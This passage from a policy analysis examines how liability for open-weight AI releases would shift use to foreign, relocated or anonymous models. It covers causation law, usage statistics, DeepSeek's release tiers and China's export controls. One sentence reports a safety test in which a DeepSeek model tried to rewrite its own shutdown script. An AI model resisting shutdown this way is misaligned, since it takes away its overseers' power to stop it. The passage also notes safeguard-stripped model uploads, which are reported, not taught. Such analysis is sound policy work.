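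Courts had settled little of this by late 2026. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot built on a large language model is a product. Whether software in general is a product remains unsettled, according to Ramakrishnan. A Missouri appeals court ruled that the Lyft ride-hailing app is one, while a California trial court ruled that social media platforms are not but let negligence claims against them proceed. None of these cases concerned published weights, and no American court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable when a stranger misuses a model it gave away.

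### When another model would have done as well

Substitutes also matter inside the lawsuit, because a claimant must show that the defendant caused the harm. This usually means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If an attacker used an American model but would have done the same damage on the same day with a freely available Chinese one, the claim seems to fail.

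In a negligence claim, the claimant also has to show that the attack would not have happened without the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, for example, the claimant has to show that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or change it enough to prevent the attack.

The but-for test can give results that differ sharply from the actual effect of a release. In civil cases, a claimant must usually show that the harm more likely than not would have been avoided without the release. Suppose 100 attackers used a careless developer's model, and 80 of them would otherwise have succeeded with a substitute. If the victims had no evidence about individual attackers and the court relied on the general rate, all 100 claims would fail, although the release caused 20 of the attacks. If only 40 would have succeeded with a substitute,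 all 100 claims would pass the test, although 40 of the attacks would have happened anyway.

Courts make an exception to the but-for test when a harm has multiple sufficient causes. In the textbook example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test neither person caused the loss. Courts avoid that result by treating both fires as causes. The exception would apply if an attacker got complete, working instructions from each of two models and used both.

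The two-fires rule fits less well when the attacker used only one model, because the other model is like a fire that nobody lit. The developer would argue that the ordinary but-for test therefore applies and defeats the claim, since the attacker would have used the other model instead. The claimant could reply that the model actually used did contribute to the harm, that the attacker's switch to another model is speculation, and that one developer's carelessness should not excuse another's. The claimant could also argue that the substitute was slower or weaker, and ask for the extra damage that the better model made possible. American courts do not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments for AI models.

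Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Ramakrishnan gives asbestos as the most important example. Another is DES, a drug whose victims often could not tell which company had made the pills that harmed them. California's Supreme Court allowed those victims to claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Judges also tend to demand less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A court could extend such reasoning to victims who cannot identify the model behind an attack. But if each developer paid only for its own market share, victims would still not collect the shares of foreign and anonymous developers they could not reach.

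If courts accept the substitute defence, q will be low for a developer whose model is no better than what is already available, and higher for one whose model makes new attacks possible. Liability would then mainly discourage the releases that would prevent the most harm if withheld. A developer's exposure would also shrink over time, because the relevant substitutes are those available when the attack takes place. A model released in January with no equal may have several substitutes by September, and a victim of an attack that autumn would find it harder to show that the release made any difference.

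## How use and uploading shift to foreign, relocated and anonymous sources

When liability leads an American developer to withhold a model, people who wanted it can download an existing foreign one at almost no cost. Over a longer period, the developer or its staff might move abroad and publish from there, though moving a laboratory is expensive. Anonymous users can also spread and alter weights, but they can do little without a model that another developer has produced.

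### Switching to models that already exist

A customer of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, can switch models by changing a name in a line of code. Someone who runs models on a personal computer can switch by downloading a different file. Switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned the old model, because it must repeat the fine-tuning and testing, and its lawyers or customers may object to a Chinese model.

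Use can move quickly when switching is this easy. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) examined the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month. Meta's share of the text they processed fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, when DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent and Xiaomi 27.2 per cent. Meta had released few new models, and customers switched to other developers' models even though Meta had not withdrawn its existing ones.

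By 2026, Chinese models led on most measures of open-model use. Lambert and Brand counted Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, along with their derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) counted downloads of everything on its site. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) instead recorded which models scientists used in their papers. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models published by developers there. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* gives OpenRouter figures that combine open and closed models.

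| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face (Hugging Face) | Year to early 2026 | 41% |
| New derivatives of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| Text processed by the top open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% |
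| Text processed by all models on OpenRouter (Open Source For You) | 3 to 9 August 2026 | 50% |
| Open models in papers that used a single model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | Study of August 2026 | 61% |
| Base models of South Korean developers' releases (Ma) | January to August 2026 | 49% |

The change in Korea is also recent. Chinese models were the basis of 1.2 per cent of new Korean releases in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 79.5 per cent in 2023 to 35.9 per cent in 2026. This happened without any liability rule, so anyone who simply compared market shares before and after a new rule would blame the rule for a trend that was already under way.

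Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for much of the Chinese lead. Constellation Research quotes an August report by Hugging Face that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with Qwen gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's next survey.

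### What download counts miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software tests fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves a large model to a million customers may download it once. The counts also omit copies that people get from cloud providers or other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

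Some published comparisons mix different kinds of download count. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) compared Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but Alibaba's figure covers all platforms and the other two cover only Hugging Face. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, still about five times Google's total, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from a Chinese trade promotion body. Lambert and Brand had counted only 942 million Qwen downloads in total up to March. Rapid growth explains part of the difference, but they also left out several types of model, such as those that only sort or search text.

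Download counts are especially weak evidence about danger. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news summary of the August report, says that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads of models whose size is known, while those with over 100 billion account for 1 per cent. National shares of downloads therefore mostly reflect small models, which are unlikely to help much with the most serious kinds of misuse.

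### From market share to leakage

The leakage rate, L, depends on what users of a withdrawn American model do next, so even a perfect count of current use would not give it. Suppose liability stops an American developer from publishing a new version. Of every 100 units of use, 30 stay with its older models, 40 move to Chinese ones, 20 move to closed American ones and 10 stop. Use of the developer's open models has fallen by 70 units, of which 40 have moved beyond the rule's reach, so L is 40/70, or 57 per cent. If the older models became obsolete and their 30 units moved to Chinese models too, L would be 70 per cent. This could happen quickly, since Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

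Some American models are popular despite China's lead. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Many users evidently choose an American model when a good one is available, which gives some support to Hedlin's claim that American releases can draw users away from Chinese ones. Liability could therefore cause a substantial fall in use (X).

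Liability for American developers would have less effect on the supply of the largest models. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest Chinese release in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, and many of these only converted a model to a different format or adjusted it for particular chips. If liability stopped an American company from publishing such a conversion, users could still download the Chinese original.

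### Developers and staff who move

A developer that wants to keep publishing can try to move beyond the rule's reach. In the earlier example of a release worth $20 million, a laboratory with no American assets faced expected damages of $1.5 million, so publishing was worth $18.5 million to it. Under a fault standard, the American company could stay and earn $9 million from a safer open release, so moving would pay only if it cost less than $9.5 million per release, including any business lost in the United States. If the company moved but kept its American customers, it would face the same $12 million in expected damages as the Chinese laboratory with American customers. Publishing would then be worth $8 million, so the company would earn more by staying even if moving were free.

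Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would behave like money launderers and shipowners. Shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid safety and labour rules without operating from either country. Nussbaum expected AI to be even harder to tie to one country, because it is easier to move than a ship. He imagined a holding company in Bermuda that licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. His forecast rests on analogy, and the article describes no AI company that has relocated.

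An AI developer would struggle to copy the shipowners. It could register a publishing company in Panama, but if its engineers and chips stayed in California, victims could try to sue the Californian business that trained the model. To escape liability more reliably, it would have to move its staff, its chips and most of its assets.

Some rules also still apply to a company after it moves abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters if it keeps its European customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It reports little documentation of this in practice so far, partly because the law was new. It also cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000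 for some systems and adds as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Companies might use a loophole to avoid costs like these, but they would rarely move a laboratory to do so. Damages for a large disaster could be much higher.

Threats to leave are weaker evidence than actual moves. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy that spring after the country's privacy regulator objected, and restored it about four weeks later. Nussbaum cites this as an example of a company changing its service because of regulation, but OpenAI had only suspended service in one country.

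Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Commentators linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and on chip sales to China. If they were right, rules can make AI companies relocate. But Manus moved closer to American investors, while a developer escaping American liability would have to move away from them.

Staff can also leave without their employer. Two of the researchers behind Meta's first LLaMA models left its Paris laboratory and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023. In Lambert and Brand's data, European models, almost entirely Mistral's at that stage, accounted for 58 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024, but only 4 per cent by February 2026. The founders had no AI liability rule to escape, so this is evidence only of what departing staff can do. A small team became a leading supplier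 within months, but could not hold that position against companies with far more money and computing power.

### Meta's withdrawal from the European market

A company can also stay where it is and refuse to supply a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which interpret images as well as text, from the European Union because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios, which reported the decision, attributed it to uncertainty over training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, rather than to the AI Act.

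That September, Meta released Llama 3.2. Europeans could use the text-only versions, but Meta's terms gave no rights in the multimodal ones to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the multimodal models.

Meta moved no engineers, and the weights were as widely available as before. The restriction led European businesses that respect licences to choose another model, but a fraudster in Lyon could ignore it and get a copy from someone elsewhere. This kind of withdrawal moves harmless users to substitutes and does little to hinder malicious ones, so it can produce leakage with almost no safety benefit.

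An American developer could not escape American liability in the same way. European authorities would find it hard to act against a company that does no business in Europe, but a California court can hear a claim against a Californian company regardless of who its licence allows to download the model. Meta's decision is therefore better evidence of how foreign developers might respond to a strict American rule than of how American ones would.

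### What anonymous uploaders can and cannot do

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a single person undid this restriction by posting a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download the weights. Meta asked sites such as GitHub to take copies down, but people kept sharing the files over peer-to-peer networks.

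The leak spread a capability that Meta had paid to create. Meta reported that training the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, took 82,432 hours of processor time. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned that model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. The fine-tuning took eight processors three hours, about 1/3,400 of the processor time Meta had used. Hobbyists can afford work on that scale, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is expensive and hard to do anonymously because chip suppliers, data centre owners and staff would all know about it.

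Anonymous uploaders depend on model weights that others publish or fail to protect. If liability leads a developer to offer a model only through its own servers, uploaders can share it only if an insider or a hacker steals the weights. They could train a smaller model to imitate it, but the imitation would usually be weaker.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that between January 2024 and March 2026, more than 1,000 accounts published about 3,500 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed. Other accounts made roughly 8,200 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made about half of those. One of the three has since disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs argues that removing an original rarely makes the model unavailable, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

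Uploaders also switch to whatever models are available. In early 2024, Chinese models were the basis of 1 per cent of the new uploads that 10a Labs traced. The share reached 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and has since been between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the popularity of Qwen rather than to a particular preference for Chinese models. If American developers stopped publishing models, uploaders would probably alter more Chinese ones, so leakage in this activity could be high.

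How easily people can install models matters more than how many are uploaded. 10a Labs counted 1,643 new programs on GitHub that used uncensored models. The number added each month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began when the models became easier to install, months before the sharpest rise in uploads. A quarter of the programs were openly malicious, and most of the rest could be used for good or bad purposes.

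These copies also make the national statistics less reliable. Unaffiliated developers' share of Hugging Face downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and much of their work is compressing or adapting other people's models. When a hobbyist repackages Qwen, a count by uploader can attribute the downloads to the hobbyist rather than to China. Some of these developers use their own names, but suing thousands of individuals would be slow and would recover little.

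### Image models removed from Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, including small add-ons that make a general model depict a particular person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, most of them on Civitai. Of the models, 96 per cent depicted women. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Making one could require only 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

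In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users copied many of them to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media counted more than 5,000 in July. That is about a seventh of the Oxford total, though the two counts used different methods and the later one left out other sites and private collections. The leakage rate is unknown because nobody measured how many images people made before and after the ban. It could be higher than a seventh, since the most popular models may have been the first to reappear.

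The case shows that re-uploading requires little once people have the files. However, the models moved from one American company to another, so they remained subject to American law. Civitai's payment companies had imposed a stricter rule than Hugging Face's. A law that applied to both sites would have blocked this move, though users could still have turned to hosts abroad. The add-ons also need a general image model to work, which the people re-uploading them did not have to train.

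### Gomes's argument about visibility

Gomes claims that restriction makes use harder to audit as users move to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. He expects these moves mainly when governments provide no supervised alternative. If governments combined restrictions with monitored and subsidised cloud services, more users would stay where someone could audit them, although those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes would prefer to keep weights open and build checks into the chips that run them, but he accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

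The $160 million chip-smuggling case he cites is not enough to calculate a leakage rate, because that also requires knowing how much the controls reduced legal sales. If they reduced sales by $1 billion, this network would have replaced 16 per cent of the lost sales, but if they reduced sales by $10 billion, it would have replaced only 1.6 per cent. Other networks may have escaped detection.

Smuggling is also a poor model of how people would respond to developer liability. A chip buyer who evades export controls needs the restricted product itself, a criminal supplier and a way past customs. Someone who loses access to a new American model can lawfully download Qwen in minutes. The smuggling figures could therefore greatly understate how much ordinary use would move to foreign models. They are also weak evidence of whether that use would be harder to see. Most people would presumably still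 download the foreign model from Hugging Face, which would see about as much as before.

The survey on workplace use of banned AI tools is even weaker evidence. A company of 10,000 would count among the 69 per cent if a single employee used a banned tool, or if the company wrongly suspected that one had. Many public AI tools are also closed chatbots whose providers can monitor use. Secretly using one avoids the employer's supervision but not the provider's, unlike switching to a model that nobody monitors.

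Gomes also points to the rapid growth of open models and of tools for running them on personal computers. This growth shows that users who wanted to leave supervised services would have alternatives. Restrictions on open models can't have caused the growth, because it happened while people could publish weights freely.

Liability for releases would also leave a supervised alternative in place, because developers could still offer their models through their own servers. By Gomes's reasoning, it should therefore displace fewer users than a ban on access would, provided closed services meet their needs. Closed services would not meet many users' needs, because of cost, confidentiality or refusals like those Hugging Face met. Gomes recommends making commercial distributors of open-weight models, including cloud providers and hosting platforms, liable for foreseeable harm. He bases this proposal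 on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes commercial suppliers of defective software liable without fault but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

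## How foreign laboratories and governments decide what to release

When an American developer withholds a model, its users can switch to existing foreign models. Foreign developers may also change what they publish, a reaction called the foreign supply response. They might publish more because they face less American competition, or less because they had been building on American weights. They might also change nothing because their plans never depended on American releases.

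Foreign developers' response to the rule affects all their users, not just those who switch from American models. In the earlier example where harm fell by 10, American use fell by 40 units, 20 of which moved abroad. Suppose, again for illustration, that people use foreign models for another 150 units a year with or without the rule. If foreign developers respond with a more capable model that causes 0.1 more harm in each of those 150 units, that adds 15 to harm, turning the fall of 10 into a rise of 5. If they become more careful instead, and each of those units causes 0.1 less harm, the total fall is 25. The basic formula leaves out both effects because it tracks only changes in the amount of use.

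### Why Chinese laboratories give their models away

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes several benefits that Chinese companies get from publishing weights. One is adoption, since developers around the world have built Alibaba's Qwen models into their work and some may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups also want investors and staff, and the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed them that an open release can attract both. Publishing weights also lets users run the models on chips that they supply, which helps Chinese laboratories because they have too few chips to serve many customers while they train their next models.

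Chinese officials have their own reasons to approve. The releases showed that China was closer to the American leaders than many had thought, and cheap open models undercut American companies' prices while Washington is restricting China's access to chips. Webster is less sure that the laboratories will earn much money this way.

Most of these motives depend little on whether American companies publish weights. The chip shortage would be the same either way. Investors and engineers mainly notice how a model compares with the best closed ones. DeepSeek's R1 became famous because it came close to a closed OpenAI model at a much lower price. The wish to undercut American companies might even grow if liability pushed more of them to sell access to closed models.

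Adoption is the motive most sensitive to American releases. Losing those releases could lead a Chinese laboratory to publish more, or to hold back its best model. A Chinese model wins more users when it has no strong American rival, which gives the laboratory more reason to publish. But the laboratory can also win those users with a weaker model. Suppose it has one model that scores 80 and an older one that scores 65, while the best American open model scores 70. It must publish the stronger model to offer the best open model. If the American model disappears, it can publish the weaker one and sell access to the stronger one. This strategy fails if a Chinese competitor publishes something better, and with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all in the market, one of them probably would.

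Meta's retreat from open models is a rough test of whether Chinese releases depend on American ones. Meta published few open models after the spring of 2025, while Chinese releases multiplied. But Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023, and R1 came out before Meta slowed down, so Chinese laboratories were not waiting for Meta to leave. Its absence may have encouraged them to continue. On this evidence, the number of Chinese releases would probably change little if American ones stopped.

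### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for a Chinese technology site. In the summary, DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights but sets conditions for withholding them. It decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its website and API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A model approved for hosted use is therefore not automatically approved for open release (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

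The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control (including models that copy or improve themselves). In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with a set of frontier models, which ChinaTechNews describes as leading closed models available through an API. The comparison puts the new model in one of three tiers.

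| Tier | The new model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
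| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must document internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis estimates how far below that level the model would remain. At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report.

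Because DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, a model with mediocre overall scores can still face strict review if it is unusually good at, say, biology. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that every model intended for open release must go through tests without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. In a recent test, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the company's filters and 12 per cent with them.

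The policy leaves DeepSeek plenty of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from departments including management, product and safety, and invites outside experts when it thinks them necessary. DeepSeek does require the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests. It is too early to know whether the policy will ever stop a release.

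DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the four in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, although the European list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. European law may have influenced DeepSeek's policy, but the resemblance could also have come through other safety frameworks, since DeepSeek refers to red lines from one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If European law was the cause, a foreign rule has already made a Chinese laboratory more careful, which is a form of negative leakage.

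### How an American decision could change DeepSeek's tier

DeepSeek measures new models against existing ones, so an American company's decision to withhold a model could affect how DeepSeek treats its own. This is an inference from the policy. Suppose the strongest downloadable model for cyberattacks is American and scores 70, the next best scores 60, and the frontier models score 90. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L1, and the company can publish it after the usual evaluations. If liability had kept the American model private, the strongest downloadable model would score 60 and the same DeepSeek model would be in L2. DeepSeek would then have to analyse it against the red lines and get the committee's approval. It might delay the release or make the model safer. Either response would be negative leakage, as in the climate studies where a policy also cut emissions outside its reach.

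Only models that score between 60 and 70 would change tier. With or without the American release, a model that scores 55 is in L1 and one that scores 75 is in L2. If the strongest downloadable model is Chinese and scores 80, withholding the American model doesn't change any model's tier. The strongest model is now more likely to be Chinese, because most capable open models are. However, an American model could still lead in a single risk area, as gpt-oss-120b did on some biology tests.

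The stricter review might also be brief. If Alibaba published a model a month later that scored 66, DeepSeek's model would return to L1 without being any safer. DeepSeek could wait for this to happen. Nobody can recall published weights, so liability would leave existing American models in the comparison and could only stop new ones from raising the standard.

The same reasoning weakens Hedlin's argument that American open releases make the world safer by drawing users away from worse models. A strong American release would also let DeepSeek publish a more dangerous model without extra review.

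### What Beijing permits

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. It did not do so for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and Webster concludes that officials did not consider these models an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control. Many people took his encouragement as a firm commitment to open models, but Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

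Webster thinks China is unlikely to clamp down when open models start to help opponents of the Communist Party, though some observers expect it to. Chinese internet users pass several identity checks, platforms monitor what they write, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may decide that open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Claude Mythos. Anthropic at first restricted that model to selected American organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

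If Webster and Witzke are right, Beijing's decisions will depend mainly on what Chinese models can do, whether or not American companies publish theirs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If American companies withdrew from open models, China's leaders might feel strong, since Chinese companies would dominate that market. But if the American companies put their effort into closed models and pulled further ahead, China's leaders might feel behind and keep encouraging open releases. The pattern is therefore too general for predicting how Beijing would respond to American liability.

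### China's export-control proposal

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The official text, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies.

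The technical limits appear in an annex. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first number is also the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Separate limits apply to models trained on sensitive Chinese data, and the proposal would ban the export of any trained on what the government classes as "core data".

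The ministries treat open models much more leniently. They exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which protects the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. New open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which exporters would receive almost as soon as they applied, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction.

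Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The proposal would therefore make it harder to install a closed model abroad under a private deal than to publish an open one worldwide.

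One part of the proposal could still affect open models. The banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities; general models are getting better at both tasks. If officials decided that a new model contained the banned technology, an automatic licence might not be available. This is a guess about how officials could apply the wording, and the ministry's explanation gives no such example.

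The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November 2026. A temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised list comes into force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, and the ministry can require registration in other cases. They have to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

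Registration does not seem to have delayed the laboratories for long. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the policy as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, even though it isn't doing so. This seems right, since officials who already receive an application for each large release could start refusing some.

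A laboratory would also struggle to escape such a refusal by moving abroad. 荣 traces the proposal partly to Manus, the Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus had abandoned it by August. New Chinese rules on overseas investment took effect in July. If Beijing did restrict open-weight releases, the supply of new Chinese models could fall quickly, and American liability would then shift far fewer releases abroad. But existing Chinese models would remain available, and American legislators have no control over Beijing's decision.

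### What foreign developers take from American weights

American releases can add to the supply of foreign models, because anyone who downloads a model can build on it. In November 2023, the Chinese start-up 01.AI published Yi-34B, which used the architecture of Meta's Llama, although 01.AI trained the weights itself. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military used a Llama model to build a tool for processing intelligence. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six smaller versions of R1, two of which it made by fine-tuning other Llama models on R1's answers. If liability had kept Llama private, the military tool and the two DeepSeek models would have needed a different base model.

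Foreign developers that adapted American models could often have used another base. DeepSeek made four of its six small versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen, so it could presumably have used Qwen for the other two. By 2026, adaptation among the biggest models mostly went the other way, with American developers building on Chinese models. An American withdrawal from open releases would therefore reduce foreign supply much less now than it would have in 2023.

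Foreign developers can also learn from closed American models through distillation, which means training their own models on another model's outputs. Open weights are more useful for this than hosted access. With the weights, an imitator can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word and learn more than it would from the finished answer, and no supplier can cut off its access. Liability that moved a model from open release to hosted access would therefore slow distillation without ending it.

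### Chips as a limit on foreign supply

A foreign laboratory would need chips to train a model that could fill the gap left by an American one. Chinese laboratories had avoided some American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

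The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips. The present gap must therefore be about six months. If an American developer withheld a model at a random point in that cycle, Moonshot's next major release would be about three months away on average now, and six months or more after the doubling. This estimate depends on a complete loss of access, but the US government may grant some of the licences the rule requires. A Chinese laboratory might also find other suppliers. TechNode reported that MiniMax's M4 model, released in December, supports Chinese-made chips.

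Chip controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train models, but they also give those laboratories more reason to publish the models they do train, because a laboratory with few chips cannot serve many customers itself. Tighter controls could therefore mean fewer Chinese models, with a larger share of them open. If the controls loosened, Chinese laboratories could train more models but might keep the best ones for paying customers.

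If liability keeps an American model from being released, the controls on training matter more than this side effect as long as that model is better than anything already published. Users would then have to wait for a new substitute, and they would wait longer if foreign laboratories had fewer chips. If a good Chinese substitute is already on Hugging Face, cutting off chips for future models does not stop people from downloading it.

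### Suppliers outside China

Mistral, a French company, is the best-known supplier of open weights outside the United States and China. Its release decisions have varied with its business. It released its first model openly in 2023, kept its flagship Mistral Large closed in February 2024, and published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. If American open models disappeared, Mistral could gain European customers, particularly those who distrust Chinese models, so it might well publish more.

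The EU's AI Act applies to Mistral, including the duties for the most capable models, from which open-source developers are not exempt. The revised Product Liability Directive also covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If users switched from an American model to a Mistral one, American liability would no longer reach that use, but many of the victims would still have an identifiable company to sue.

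Several governments also pay for open models to reduce their countries' dependence on foreign companies. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in 2025, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models. If American developers stopped releasing open models, the political case for such projects would be stronger, though most have far less computing power than the leading companies.

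Where developers mainly adapt other people's models, fewer American releases could lead them to use more Chinese models. A South Korean company that lost access to new American weights, for example, could train a model from scratch, but fine-tuning Qwen would be much cheaper.

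## How close the available substitutes are

A foreign open model can replace a withheld American one for an attacker only if the attacker can run it and it is good enough for the same harmful task. Researchers usually report the capability of open models as a lag, the time between one model's release and the release of a comparable model of another kind. Nearly all published lags compare open models with closed ones, but the effect of liability depends on the gap between American and foreign open models.

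### How far open models trail closed ones

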